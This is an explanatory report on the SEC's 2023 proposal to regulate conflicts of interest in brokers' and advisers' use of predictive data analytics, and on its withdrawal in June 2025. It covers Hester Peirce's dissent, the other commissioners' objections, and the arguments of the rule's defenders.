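# The SEC's 2025 withdrawal of the predictive data analytics rule and Hester Peirce's part in it

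## What the SEC proposed in 2023 and how it withdrew the proposal in 2025

On June 12, 2025, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) withdrew a proposed rule on conflicts of interest that arise when brokers and investment advisers use AI and other predictive software with their customers. It dropped 13 other proposals in the same document and gave no reasons.

The SEC is the federal regulator of the securities markets. It has up to five commissioners, whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent, and no more than three may belong to one party. The president also picks the chair, who directs the staff and decides which rules they work on but has only one vote. The Commission normally makes a rule by voting to publish a proposal, inviting and considering public comments, and then voting on a final text, a procedure called notice and comment. A proposal binds nobody until the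 final vote, which the 2023 proposal never reached.

### What firms already owed their customers

The proposal covered broker-dealers and investment advisers. A broker-dealer trades securities for customers or for itself, and often earns a commission on each trade. An investment adviser is paid to give advice about securities, commonly with a percentage of the client's assets. Either arrangement can create a conflict between the firm's interests and the customer's. The SEC explained in the text of the proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), that commissions give a broker a reason to encourage frequent trading, and asset-based fees give an adviser a reason to urge clients to move savings from a workplace retirement plan into an account the adviser manages.

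Existing law has separate rules on such conflicts for investment advisers and broker-dealers. Investment advisers owe a fiduciary duty to serve the client's best interest and not put their own first. They must eliminate a conflict or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent, and if no disclosure could achieve that, they must take other steps. Regulation Best Interest, which the SEC adopted in 2019, requires broker-dealers to act in a retail customer's best interest when they make a recommendation. They must also keep written policies for identifying conflicts and, at a minimum, disclosing or eliminating them. Some conflicts already require more than disclosure. For instance, a firm must mitigate the conflicts of its individual brokers and eliminate sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.

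Regulation Best Interest applies only to recommendations, and much of what a trading app shows its users is arguably not a recommendation. This may include news alerts, research pages and prompts to trade. The 2023 proposal would have covered them, and it would not have let firms address a conflict of interest through disclosure alone.

### The proposal, step by step

The Commission proposed two nearly identical rules, one for broker-dealers and one for the investment advisers registered with it. Both used the term "covered technology" for any analytical or computational method, such as an algorithm, model or correlation matrix, that optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts or directs investors' investment-related behavior or outcomes. The definition included neural networks and large language models, but also more ordinary tools. It would have covered a spreadsheet that used past correlations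 between the business cycle and market returns to recommend how a customer should divide savings among asset classes, and an off-the-shelf language program that drafts a firm's advertisements. The Commission excluded tools that only provide information, such as a web page showing an account balance and past performance, and chatbots that reset passwords.

The proposed rules applied only where a firm used the technology in an "investor interaction", which meant nearly any contact with an investor: giving information, soliciting business, or trading in an account over which the firm has discretion. They applied even if an employee passed on the technology's output. For example, if a broker used a model to choose a product and then recommended it by email, the email was an investor interaction. The rules did not cover back-office work such as routing orders and settling trades, purely clerical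 contacts, or contacts that served only to meet a legal obligation. For broker-dealers, the rules protected individuals investing for personal or household purposes, while for advisers they protected every client, including institutions, as well as investors in the funds the adviser runs.

Under the proposal, a conflict of interest existed whenever a covered technology took into consideration an interest of the firm or of an individual associated with it, regardless of how much weight that interest carried or how it affected the customer. A single factor favorable to the firm among thousands was enough. The Commission accepted that this definition would cover many harmless cases, but argued that a firm cannot tell harmless factors from harmful ones until it has examined them.

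A firm would first have had to evaluate each use, and each reasonably foreseeable use, of a covered technology with investors to find any conflicts. It would have had to test the technology before putting it into service, before any material modification, and periodically afterwards, at intervals it chose. The Commission did not prescribe a method. For a simple spreadsheet, checking the factors and their weights might be enough. For complicated systems, the SEC suggested reviewing the source code, building in features that explain the model's outputs, or A/B testing, which here means running the model with and without the factor that favors the firm and comparing the results. A firm that licensed its software from a vendor would have had the same responsibility as one that wrote its own. The Commission conceded that firms unable to identify all the conflicts in an opaque "black box" model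 would probably not meet the evaluation requirement. They would have had to modify the model, restrict its use, or stop using it.

A firm that found a conflict would have had to determine whether it placed the firm's interest ahead of investors' interests. In one of the Commission's examples, an adviser's financial model displays the performance fee the adviser would earn if an investment did well. This is a conflict under the proposed definition, but a harmless one if the outcome for the client is at least as good as it would be without that figure. If the model screens out investments with acceptable returns because the fee would be too small, the conflict places the adviser's interest ahead of the client's.

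The rules would have required firms to promptly eliminate or neutralize only those conflicts that put the firm's interests ahead of its customers'. For example, a robo-adviser, an online service that manages portfolios by algorithm, might steer clients into its own funds when cheaper or more suitable ones are available. It could eliminate the conflict by removing the data that lets the algorithm tell which funds are the firm's own, or neutralize it by giving enough extra weight to cost or risk-adjusted return that the firm's interest no longer prevailed. Disclosure alone would not have been enough, because the SEC reasoned that software can spread a conflict across a customer base too fast for timely disclosure to keep up. The rules exempted conflicts that exist solely because a firm wants to open new accounts, but did not exempt nudging customers toward options or margin trading, which can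 be especially profitable for the firm.

The proposal would also have required firms to adopt written policies describing how they carried out each of these steps, to describe the material features of every covered technology and its conflicts, and to review all of this at least once a year. Firms would have had to keep records of all covered technologies they used with investors, the dates and methods of their tests, and each time they altered, overrode or disabled a technology. These duties would have applied to any firm that used covered technology with investors, whether or not it found a conflict that needed fixing. Because the definition of covered technology was so broad, many firms would have had to document many ordinary tools.

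### The vote, the comments and the plan to try again

The Commission issued the proposal on July 26, 2023, by a 3–2 vote (Powell, 2023, *SEC proposes rules on predictive analytics, internet advisers*). Chair Gary Gensler, Caroline Crenshaw and Jaime Lizárraga voted for it, and Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda voted against. Peirce objected, among other things, that it rejected disclosure as an option. In the SEC's *Statement on Conflicts of Interest Related to Uses of Predictive Data Analytics*, Gensler traced the proposal to a 2021 staff report on the frenzied trading in GameStop shares and to a request for public comment the same year.

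The comment period closed on October 10, 2023. InsuranceNewsNet's *SEC rule on data analytics praised by consumer groups, ripped by industry* counted 53 letters around that date, most of them from industry and opposed to the proposal. Two weeks later, Markets Media's *SIFMA* (2023), a post by the securities industry's main trade association and its lawyers, counted nearly 100. SIFMA was itself a leading opponent, but both accounts report that most letters opposed the proposal. Supporters included the Consumer Federation of America. The SEC's public file, *Comments on Conflicts of Interest*, also lists many private individuals and a few dozen form letters. The volume was unremarkable compared with the 2021 request for comment, which drew more than 2,300 responses, helped by a short online form for retail investors.

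The content of the letters did more damage. SIFMA argued that existing rules already addressed the problem, that the definitions covered routine technology unrelated to the Commission's stated concerns, and that firms could not in practice weigh interests as the proposal required. It added that adoption would be "arbitrary and capricious", the standard on which courts strike down agency rules, which reads as a warning of a lawsuit. William Birdthistle, a key drafter of the proposal who had led the SEC division responsible for investment advisers, told a congressional hearing in September 2023 that the breadth of the definition concerned him too, and he invited commenters to suggest alternatives.

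By spring 2024, Gensler was preparing to revise the proposal's text, though not its aim. Mulholland reports in *SEC Considering Modified Version of Much Maligned Predictive Data Analytics Proposal* that Gensler said on May 16 he had asked staff to consider seeking comment on a modified version. A week later he told an industry conference that he had been persuaded by the substance of the comment letters, not by their number or who wrote them, and that he could not prejudge the outcome because he was one vote of five. freewritings.law (2025) later described this as a commitment to re-propose the rules, which is firmer than what Gensler said in May.

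The plan became official on July 8, 2024, when the SEC released a statement from Gensler on a regulatory agenda that listed the rule to be proposed a second time, according to Orrick's *SEC to issue second rounds of NPRM for RIA custody rule* (2024). The target was October 2024, though PLANADVISER's *Swing Pricing, Predictive Analytics, Safeguarding SEC Proposals to be Re-Proposed* noted that the date was not binding. The date slipped, and *The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Looks Ahead to 2025*, from IPA, a trade group for alternative investments, projected the new version for 2025 and still called it a priority for Gensler. The Commission never published a new version.

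### Whose Commission withdrew it

Gensler left office in January 2025, when the presidency changed hands, and Uyeda became acting chair. Uyeda had voted against the proposal and spoke on the regulation of AI that March, but the Commission withdrew the proposal under his successor, Paul Atkins. President Trump nominated Atkins as chairman on January 20, the Senate confirmed him on April 9, and he took the oath on April 21, as the SEC (2025) announced that day. When the Commission issued the withdrawal notice on June 12, Atkins had been chairman for seven weeks and Uyeda was an ordinary commissioner again, alongside Peirce. Staff may well have begun preparing the withdrawal list under Uyeda.

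The SEC's notice, *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions* (2025), takes up three pages of the June 17 Federal Register. It describes each proposal briefly and neutrally under its own heading, without criticizing the predictive data analytics rule or answering the arguments for it. In *SEC Withdraws 14 Rulemaking Proposals, Including Rule 14a-8 Amendments*, Ervine (2025) counted one proposal on corporate disclosure and governance, which concerned shareholder proposals, and 13 on investment management and trading. Those 13 included rules on how advisers safeguard client assets, outsource work and describe their environmental and social investing, and on cybersecurity, stock-exchange pricing and brokers' duty to get customers the best available terms on a trade.

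Thirteen of the 14 withdrawn proposals date from Gensler's tenure. The other was published on October 16, 2020, six months before he arrived, according to the list of citations in *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2025), the SEC's web page for the withdrawal. The Commission was therefore slightly wrong to describe the whole batch as dating from March 2022 to November 2023.

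### What the withdrawal changed in law

The same web page is labeled "Final Rule", which could mislead readers because the SEC never adopted a final rule on the subject. The withdrawal did not repeal any existing requirements. An adviser with a skewed algorithm still owed clients the same fiduciary duty, and Regulation Best Interest still governed a broker-dealer's recommendations, whether a person or a program produced them.

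While the 2023 proposal was pending, a majority of the Commission could in principle have adopted a version of it based on the comments already received, as long as the changes were not so large that the public had no fair chance to address them. The Commission has now stated that it does not intend to issue a final rule and that any future action will begin with a new proposal. A later majority that wanted such a rule would have to draft a text, analyze its costs and benefits again, take a new round of comments and vote twice. The old comment letters remain on the SEC's website, but they address a withdrawn proposal and cannot be the basis for a final rule.

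The regulatory agenda gives a different date for the withdrawal. In the spring 2025 edition, which did not appear in the Federal Register until that September, the SEC (2025) listed the rule among completed actions and marked it "Withdrawn 04/21/25", the day Atkins took the oath. Eight other entries bear the same date. One of them, on mutual fund fees, had never been published as a proposal, so the date must record when an item left the chairman's agenda, not when the Commission formally withdrew a text. Atkins used the same agenda to announce plans for new proposals on the custody of client assets and on shareholder proposals, two subjects from the June list. The entries printed in the Federal Register included no such plan for predictive data analytics.

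## Why Peirce, Uyeda and Atkins opposed the rule

The Commission never explained why it dropped the predictive data analytics proposal. Its reasons can only be inferred from what the three Republican commissioners said on other occasions, chiefly in Peirce and Uyeda's 2023 dissents and March 2025 speeches, and in Atkins's Senate testimony nine days before the withdrawal.

The SEC gave the Financial Times one short explanation for all 14 withdrawals. It said it was getting back to "promoting, rather than stifling, innovation" and should not tell markets to stand still (Palma, Clarfelt and Platt, *Trump SEC chair scraps proposed market rules as he charts new path*). This reason fits a rule about AI better than it fits the cybersecurity rules in the same batch, whose withdrawal surprised some experts. An SEC spokesperson declined to discuss the cybersecurity decision with Cybersecurity Dive,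 a trade publication.

### Peirce's dissent

Peirce had been a commissioner since January 2018 and before that had researched financial regulation at George Mason University's Mercatus Center. On the day of the 2023 vote she delivered a dissent, which the SEC published as *Through the Looking Glass*. It makes four main arguments and ends with ten questions to the staff, some of them more pointed than the arguments.

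Peirce first disputed the SEC's assurance that the rule was neutral between technologies. She argued that it subjected AI and similar tools to a uniquely onerous review, which amounted to "banning technologies we do not like." She cited the SEC's own admission that compliance costs might lead a firm to give up automated advice, in which case investors would lose the benefits and might pay more for what remained. But the rule also covered spreadsheets and pricing formulas, so it is hard to describe as an attack on AI in particular. Peirce half conceded this in one of her questions, where she allowed that the rule might be neutral because it covered so much. Her better point may be the comparison with people. She asked whether humans aren't even more complex than AI, which the SEC thought so complex that it needed special rules.

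Peirce found the proposal's treatment of disclosure in many ways its most troubling part. US securities law largely leaves investors free to make their own choices as long as firms disclose the relevant facts, which assumes that investors can think for themselves. She read the SEC as arguing that investors are powerless against software designed to exploit their psychology. She saw no obvious limit to that argument and asked whether the Commission would next make investment decisions for people it considered incapable. She also asked the staff which other rules would have to change if people cannot withstand a technological nudge.

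Peirce's summary of the SEC's position goes further than the passages she quoted in her notes. One of the SEC's reasons there was the practical one that a single disclosure at the start of a relationship would be too long or too vague to cover conflicts that change with each interaction. Peirce also accused the SEC of hinting that some investors are especially vulnerable because of their sex, age, height or parents' education, but the footnote she cited refers to research in which those traits predicted attitudes toward risk, not vulnerability. The SEC did also make a psychological argument, writing of habit-forming design and of messages tailored to each investor's "proclivities", and Peirce's question about the limits of that argument applies.

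Third, she argued that the rule duplicated existing duties. The SEC itself described firms' existing obligations as extensive and the rule as a supplement to them. Peirce argued that those obligations and the rules of FINRA, the industry's self-regulatory body, already required firms to identify and mitigate conflicts in the technology they used. She added that the SEC could already pursue firms that failed to do so. Instead of standalone rules, she proposed guidance or a roundtable on topics such as adaptive AI.

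Because the proposal covered nearly all interactions with investors and not only recommendations, Peirce asked whether the SEC had the authority to apply it to broker-dealers, and whether it was a "backdoor attempt to expand Regulation Best Interest". The second question conflicts somewhat with the argument that the proposal duplicated existing requirements, since a rule that expands Regulation Best Interest does more than repeat it. The duplication argument is therefore stronger for advisers, whose fiduciary duty covers the whole relationship with a client, than for a broker's trading app that prompts its users without recommending anything.

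Finally, Peirce argued that firms could not comply. The SEC presented its testing requirement as flexible, but she thought the conditions on a firm's choice of method left little of that flexibility. She asked how a firm could be confident that it had tested enough to find one conflicted factor among thousands, and what firm would feel ready for an SEC examination.

Peirce also doubted the SEC's estimates of the compliance burden. The SEC put the direct burden at 25 hours initially and 12.5 hours a year thereafter for a firm with simple technology, and at 350 and then 175 hours for a firm with complex technology. Peirce could not reconcile those numbers with the procedures the proposal described, and asked the staff to explain what a "simple" firm would look like. She expected small firms to suffer most. The SEC had written that the rules "could" act as a barrier to entry, and she asked why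 it had not written "would". She suspected that only the largest firms would have the staff to do the testing, and that the rest would abandon useful tools.

In March 2025 the SEC held a roundtable on AI in the financial industry, the kind of event Peirce had suggested. In her remarks, which the SEC published as *Artificial Fears and Human Intelligence*, she said the Commission "fell victim to the sensationalism" surrounding AI when it tried to regulate predictive data analytics "broadly and clumsily". She did not rule out that AI in finance could pose risks or that the SEC might have a role in dealing with them, but she wanted any action to start from a thorough understanding of a particular problem and of why regulation was the right solution. She said the SEC regulates humans the same way. She asked the panelists whether firms needed guidance, how to keep it from going out of date, and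 how to keep the worst cases of misuse from defining the rules. She did not describe an AI rule that she would support.

### Uyeda's objections

Uyeda was less dismissive of the subject. In his 2023 dissent, *Statement on the Proposals re: Conflicts of Interest*, he called AI in financial markets an important topic and acknowledged a "potential dark side" that could harm market integrity. But he thought the Commission had chosen the wrong part of the topic to address. The proposal dealt with conflicts, which the SEC had already addressed in 2019 when it adopted Regulation Best Interest, issued long guidance on advisers' fiduciary duty, and introduced Form CRS, a summary meant to get professionals talking with customers about conflicts and other matters.

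His main complaint was that the rule was too broad. He argued that a desktop calculator, and perhaps even an abacus, might qualify as covered technology, and a firm would then have to document why its calculator posed no conflict of interest. He predicted that firms would treat compliance as a formality or avoid automation.

On one point he came closer to the rule's supporters than Peirce did. He recognized that some of a broker-dealer's interactions with investors are not recommendations and so fall outside Regulation Best Interest. He said that if the SEC wanted to address that "perceived gap", it should have narrowed the proposal. A redraft could have met this objection, though he did not promise to vote for a narrower rule, and the word "perceived" leaves it unclear whether he thought the gap was real.

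### Objections to Gensler's rulemaking in general

Uyeda's statement also included a complaint that had little to do with AI. He said the SEC had repeatedly put outlandish provisions in its proposals, which drew commenters' attention, and then adopted a different approach that the public had never fully seen. He developed this criticism as acting chairman on March 17, 2025, in his *Remarks to the Investment Company Institute's 2025 Investment Management Conference*. The institute is the trade association for investment funds.

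In that speech Uyeda said the Commission could consider withdrawing or re-proposing existing proposals, and listed four that concerned him. He called one "digital engagement practices", a term for features such as the prompts and game-like rewards in trading apps. He almost certainly meant the predictive data analytics rule, because he cited his 2023 statement on it in a footnote. He did not say whether it should be withdrawn or re-proposed. The only proposal for which he said he had asked staff to consider withdrawal, among other options, was a different one, on safeguarding client assets.

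Most of the speech concerned procedure, and some of that criticism does not fit this rule. Uyeda objected that the SEC under Gensler had often given the public only 30 or 45 days to comment, but the comment period for this rule closed eleven weeks after the vote. He also said that when the Commission considers significant changes to a proposal, it should publish a new version and take comments again, as Gensler had planned to do with this rule. Procedure alone gave Uyeda little reason to prefer withdrawal. His objections to the rule itself probably mattered more, as did his two tests for any new rule: whether it addresses an identified problem within the SEC's authority, and whether it would be effective without being costly.

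Atkins had said less than Peirce and Uyeda. In his June 3, 2025 *Testimony Before the United States Senate Appropriations Subcommittee on Financial Services*, he promised a return to "regular order" in rulemaking, with comment periods that were not artificially short. He said the SEC would consider how rules overlap and how regulatory burdens build up, in keeping with its duty to weigh costs and benefits. He did not mention predictive data analytics. The law firm Seward & Kissel quoted this passage in its client alert, *SEC Withdraws 14 Proposed Rules Impacting Investment Advisers, Investment Companies and Broker-Dealers* (2025), and noted that the withdrawal followed the testimony. The remark on overlap matches what Peirce and Uyeda had said about duplication, but it is a general principle that Atkins could have applied to almost any of the 14 proposals.

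John Coffee, a professor at Columbia Law School, told Palma and colleagues that the move was unusual and looked "deliberately designed to be a rejection of Gensler". President Trump had also ordered the SEC and other independent agencies in February to submit draft regulations for review. The predictive data analytics rule was vulnerable because Peirce and Uyeda, two of the three commissioners in the new majority, had voted against it on its merits, and Atkins, the third, was withdrawing nearly everything Gensler had left unfinished.

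### Who asked for the withdrawal

Republicans in Congress had been pressing for withdrawal since September 2023, two months after the SEC proposed the rule. That month, Representatives Ann Wagner and French Hill and Senators Bill Hagerty and Mike Rounds wrote to Gensler that the proposal's true purpose seemed to be rewriting Regulation Best Interest and other rules that worked well, according to *Wagner, Hill, Hagerty, Rounds Slam SEC's Predictive Data Proposal*, from Wagner's office. Hagerty and Senator Ted Cruz proposed a bill, the Protecting Innovation in Investment Act, to bar the SEC from finalizing the rule.

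Hill and Hagerty, who had both helped write the letter, had more power over the agency by 2025. Hill chaired the House Financial Services Committee, which wrote to Uyeda on March 31 with a list of 14 final and proposed rules to withdraw. Finadium's *US House Financial Services letter to the SEC on 14 rules* shows the predictive data analytics proposal seventh on the list. Hagerty chaired the Senate subcommittee that handles the SEC's budget and heard Atkins's testimony. After the withdrawal, Hill commended the SEC for dropping "misguided" proposals that burdened consumers and financial institutions, BenefitsPRO (2025) reported.

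The industry's reasons were close to Peirce's. The Insured Retirement Institute, a retirement-income trade association, had urged the SEC to withdraw the rule and backed the Cruz-Hagerty bill. It argued in 401(k) Specialist's *SEC Pulls Back 14 Proposed Rules from Prior Administration* that the proposal would have covered nearly all technology used in marketing, research and even investor education, which it considered appropriately regulated already. The Investment Company Institute also welcomed the withdrawal. Its general counsel, Paul Cellupica, who had introduced Uyeda at the March conference, told the Financial Times that the group had explicitly asked the SEC not to follow up on the proposals. Lance Dial, a partner at the law firm K&L Gates, said "good riddance" to most of the 14 proposals but added that the SEC had not necessarily abandoned their goals and could pursue them in other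 ways.

Free-market think tanks had made a similar case. During the comment period, the Competitive Enterprise Institute called the proposal fundamentally flawed in *The SEC's misguided attempt to regulate AI* and objected that the SEC had not estimated any benefits to weigh against the costs. This went further than Peirce, who mostly questioned the cost figures. The libertarian Cato Institute had argued in a 2021 letter, before the SEC proposed the rule, that existing rules could handle any problems with digital engagement. Peirce cited that letter in her dissent, along with letters from Morgan Stanley and the online adviser Wealthfront. She and the industry had evidently been using the same arguments for some time, so their agreement in 2025 is weak evidence that either persuaded the other.

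### Peirce's part in the withdrawal

Peirce wrote the fullest case against the rule, but there is no evidence that she led its withdrawal. She was one of four commissioners in June 2025, with Atkins, Uyeda and Crenshaw. Atkins, as chairman, controlled the agenda, and the Financial Times attributed the decision to him. Neither the SEC's page on the withdrawal nor the newspaper's report includes a vote count. Crenshaw was the only one of the four who had voted for the proposal, and neither she nor Peirce appears to have issued a statement about the withdrawal notice.

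Peirce's vote may still have mattered, because Atkins and Uyeda would have needed it to avoid a tie if Crenshaw opposed the withdrawal. She may also have had informal influence, since she had worked as counsel to Atkins when he was a commissioner in the 2000s. But her main assignment in 2025 was the SEC's crypto task force. When she left, her two remaining colleagues praised that work at length in *Statement on Departure of Commissioner Hester Peirce* (2026) and mentioned neither AI nor this rule.

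### Her later comments and departure

Peirce continued to cite the proposal as a warning. On December 4, 2025, the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee discussed a draft recommendation that public companies disclose more about their use of AI. In her remarks, *Iceboxes And Soapboxes*, Peirce asked whether standardized disclosure would draw the same criticism as the SEC's predictive data analytics proposal, which critics feared would discourage firms from using AI. She also asked why the Commission should define AI rather than leave that to the companies using it.

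This position is consistent with Peirce's strong defense of disclosure in 2023, because she favors broad principles under which each company tells investors what is material to its own business. She objects to a list of required statements about whatever technology is in the news. She worried, for example, that companies required to describe their board's oversight of AI would set up committees they did not need. She did not mention AI in her remarks to the same advisory committee in March 2026.

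Later in her final year she spoke at a SIFMA compliance seminar. Katten's *SEC Commissioner Peirce Addresses Industry* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes her as criticizing earlier rulemaking for its "suspicious view of using new technology" and saying that the SEC should want people to use it. She hoped AI would help firms detect bad actors and help the SEC conduct more thorough examinations. In Katten's paraphrase, she also made clear that firms remain responsible for the actions of their AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with some independence. This is consistent with the argument in her dissent that a firm's existing duties apply whatever tool it uses, so the tool needs no rule of its own. That position leaves open which duties apply when an agent does something other than make a recommendation.

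In a farewell speech in June 2026, Peirce listed some "boring basics" that she thought people with differing views could agree on. One was letting firms use new technology to improve disclosure to investors, according to GRIP, a compliance news service. When Law360 asked about her nickname, "Crypto Mom", in *Exit Interview*, she said that she did not mind it, but that investors should know that "the government is never your mom."

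Peirce's term expired in June 2025, the month of the withdrawal, but she stayed on because commissioners can serve for up to 18 months past their terms. She stepped down on October 2, 2026, to teach at Regent University School of Law in Virginia, leaving Atkins and Uyeda as the only commissioners. Crenshaw had resigned in January, and Chief Investment Officer's *SEC Dwindles to 2 Commissioners This Week* reported that Trump had not replaced the Democrats who left.

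## The case for the rule and its defenders' response to the withdrawal

Peirce thought investors could look after themselves if firms told them the relevant facts. Gensler argued that software had changed what firms could do with investors, and that the relevant facts were becoming hard to state.

In the statement that the SEC published on the day of the 2023 vote, Gensler began by saying that models can increasingly estimate how a particular person will respond to a message, a product or a price, so a firm can send each customer a different one. As an example, he said that his mother used to dress him in green and his twin brother in red, and that he suspects he now reacts less favorably to green prompts. A brokerage app could detect that and show him another color. Gensler asked whether the app would do so to help his investment decisions or to increase the firm's revenue. If the software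 optimizes for the firm's interests as well as the customer's, a conflict can arise, and it can affect the firm's whole customer base.

The example is trivial, but it shows why disclosure is difficult. The firm may not know that its model avoids green for one customer, the customer is unlikely to notice, and the model may do something else next month. The SEC's proposal described two ways software could come to favor the firm. Someone may design it to, or the firm may fail to understand or supervise a model that drifts toward investments more profitable for the firm. In the second case, a disclosure written when the customer opens an account would have to describe behavior that has not yet appeared.

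Gensler acknowledged that existing duties covered advice and recommendations. He was concerned about interactions that were neither, a gap that Uyeda said a narrower proposal could have addressed. Gensler's statement is more persuasive about that gap than about the rest of the rule.

### Gensler's separate warning about financial crises

The rule was meant to protect investors, not to address Gensler's warning that AI could cause a financial crisis. He had discussed the two subjects separately in the SEC's *Prepared Remarks Before the Asset Management Advisory Committee* (2021). He first asked how to protect investors from platforms that optimize for revenue, at what point a prompt becomes a recommendation, and whether models trained on historical data would treat people unfairly by race or gender. He then raised the system-wide problem that if many firms relied on a few sources of data,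 their models might push them all into the same trades.

The 2023 proposal addressed the first of these questions and made the second less important, because it covered prompts whether or not they were recommendations. It would have done nothing about herding. If fifty firms licensed the same model, and the model took no account of any firm's interests, they would all have complied with the rule but might still have told their customers to sell on the same afternoon.

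### What the investor advocates said existing law missed

The Consumer Federation of America (2023), an association of more than 250 consumer groups, reviewed the existing rules one by one and argued that, because Regulation Best Interest covers only recommendations, brokers have a reason to steer customers without making any. Even where the rule applies, it is stricter about individual brokers' conflicts of interest than about the firm's own, which in many cases the firm need only disclose. Customers of apps such as Robinhood and Webull seldom deal with a human broker, so most of the conflicts there are the firm's. Replacing brokers with software can therefore move a firm from the stricter duty to the looser one. This is a good answer to Peirce's claim that the existing duties work the same way whatever tool a firm uses.

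The federation also doubted that fraud law was enough, because the main antifraud rule requires proof that someone acted knowingly or recklessly. That is hard to prove if the software learned the offending behavior by itself. But the federation conceded in a footnote that the SEC can bring fraud claims under another provision without proving intent, which weakens this part of its argument.

The federation's argument on disclosure also has a problem. The federation doubted that any firm could describe an algorithmic conflict clearly enough to satisfy Regulation Best Interest or an adviser's fiduciary duty. But in 2019 the SEC had said that a broker-dealer that cannot fully disclose a conflict should eliminate it, or reduce it until disclosure is possible. So if the federation is right, existing law already requires more than disclosure when a broker makes a recommendation, which is close to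 Peirce's argument. They may differ partly over compliance, since the federation believed that many advisers still disclose conflicts in ways their clients are unlikely to understand.

The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), whose members include the securities regulators of all 50 states, supported the proposal. In its comment letter, NASAA (2023) reported that many firms relied too heavily on disclosure to comply with Regulation Best Interest. It also argued that a rule would be better than the guidance Peirce had suggested, because guidance followed by examinations, risk alerts and finally enforcement would take years and produce inconsistent results.

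NASAA's best point about disclosure is that when a conflict is built into a model that allocates a portfolio, the investor may be unable to tell when it is operating. "Disclosure is not helpful when an informed investor cannot do anything about it," NASAA wrote. It added that a broker acting in good faith could pass on conflicted advice for the same reason, having relied on a tool the firm supplied. Peirce's objection that the SEC was treating adults as incapable does not really answer the point about disclosure, which does not assume that investors are weak or gullible.

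Better Markets (2023), a nonprofit founded after the 2008 financial crisis to push for Wall Street reform, argued that a biased algorithm affects every client, whereas only some human brokers give in to a bad incentive. It thought that a firm unable to work out what conflicts its software had should not be allowed to use the software on clients. Peirce had treated the same difficulty in identifying conflicts as a reason to reject the rule.

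Its main example was Charles Schwab, which agreed in 2022 to pay a $135 million penalty over how it had marketed its robo-adviser. Schwab had advertised portfolios without advisory fees, but the portfolios held a preset share of cash, on which an affiliate earned income. The case shows that the conflict is real and that the SEC could act against a firm under existing law, though only after customers had been exposed.

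The advocates offered less evidence about software that learns what influences each individual. The federation cited research in which push notifications led investors to trade more and to borrow more for their trades. It also cited a survey by Britain's financial regulator of 3,000 users of five investing apps. In three of the apps, between a fifth and a quarter of users showed signs of being at risk of problem gambling. The notification research supports the claim that prompts can change behavior, but the survey does not show that the apps caused the gambling risk, since people inclined to gamble may seek out such apps. Neither study tested a system that tailors its prompts to each person, which was the danger Gensler had described.

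Americans for Financial Reform's education fund joined the federation and the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank, in a shorter letter that made much the same case.

### The academic defense

Law professors Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards (2023) also supported the rule in *Comment letter of scholars of securities regulation, financial advice, and technology law*, and wanted it to cover indirect influence. An app that never suggests a trade can still choose which news stories a customer sees, or send an alert when a stock in the customer's portfolio becomes volatile. They thought a rule limited to advice and recommendations would not cover these practices.

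James Tierney developed the argument, which he called the "Netflix problem", in a paper he sent the SEC the following January, *Supplemental comment letter from Prof. James Tierney, Chicago-Kent College of Law* (Tierney, 2024). Netflix's algorithm learns what keeps people watching, and viewers may be glad of it. A broker can use the same methods to keep people trading, but the customer's interests are then more likely to diverge from the firm's. Tierney did not expect competition to correct this, because retail investors cannot easily see what the software is doing or judge whether it has served them badly. He therefore defended the move from disclosing conflicts to eliminating them, which Peirce found most troubling, though he agreed with her that it was a fundamental change. He also noted that firms use data analytics in very different ways, and that disclosure or competition may deal with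 some of the resulting conflicts better than others.

The professors also defended the SEC's authority to adopt the rule. The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, lets the SEC restrict "certain sales practices, conflicts of interest, and compensation schemes" of brokers and advisers. Opponents pointed out that this power appears under the heading "Other Matters", after a section on harmonizing the standards for the two professions, and argued that it covers only that harmonization. The professors and Better Markets replied that a heading cannot override the plain words of a statute. The professors were less sure that the courts would agree, and expected the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi to be hostile, but they did not think the SEC should give up in advance.

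Better Markets said it was wrong to claim that the SEC had not analyzed the rule's benefits. The SEC had described them without quantifying them, as agencies often do for benefits such as investor protection. That is a fair reply, but it still leaves no way to judge whether the protection would be worth the cost of testing and documenting a great many harmless tools.

### What supporters wanted to change

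Several supporters shared the critics' concern about the rule's breadth. NASAA did not believe the SEC meant to cover spreadsheets and calculators, although one of the SEC's examples was a spreadsheet. NASAA suggested limiting the rule to tools that could create a conflict through the way they operate. This would have excluded a spreadsheet of fees that a broker consults before deciding what to recommend. Firms would still have had to examine doubtful tools to learn whether the rule covered them. NASAA also wanted the SEC to consider letting firms address some of the more transparent conflicts through disclosure, and to give firms at least a year to prepare.

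NASAA wanted a stricter rule in another respect. It proposed that a conflict should exist whenever a broker's technology causes an investor to trade. It feared that a firm could otherwise justify a feature designed to keep people in the app by reasoning that investors ought to spend time thinking about their investments. But the proposed wording was so broad that, read literally, it would have treated a reminder that led someone to buy a cheap index fund as a conflict.

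Tierney, Langvardt and Edwards asked the SEC to define the limits of "indirect" use so that the rule would not cover ordinary search engines or general financial education. They also suggested phasing the rule in, starting with retail investors.

The Consumer Federation of America wanted the SEC to keep the proposal's full scope and close what it saw as a loophole, because the definition of a conflict apparently left out the interests of affiliated companies. One of its examples was an adviser whose software steers clients into a cash program that earns money for an affiliated bank. Schwab had this kind of arrangement, so if the federation read the definition correctly, the proposal might not have covered the case Better Markets used to justify it.

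The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee was divided. Powell (2024) reported in *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC’s predictive analytics proposal* that a majority wanted narrower definitions and more emphasis on disclosure. Some members voted against the recommendation because they thought it drew attention away from neutralizing conflicts. Later that month Better Markets sent the SEC a second letter, summarized in its *SEC’s Predictive Data Analytics Rule Will Help Eliminate Conflicts Of Interest* (2024). The letter rejected the claims that the rule was unnecessary, that it wrongly went beyond disclosure and that it was too broad. By then some of the rule's supporters had accepted part of the criticism that it was too broad.

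### A quiet response in 2025

The withdrawal drew little protest. Better Markets, the Consumer Federation of America and Americans for Financial Reform do not appear to have issued statements about this rule in June 2025. They may have seen the decision coming, and the rule was one of 14 proposals withdrawn. Law firms produced much of the immediate commentary, and some were more interested in other proposals. *SEC Withdraws Gensler-Era Shareholder Proposal Rule* (Marcus, Tropp and colleagues, 2025), for instance, led with the proposal on shareholder votes.

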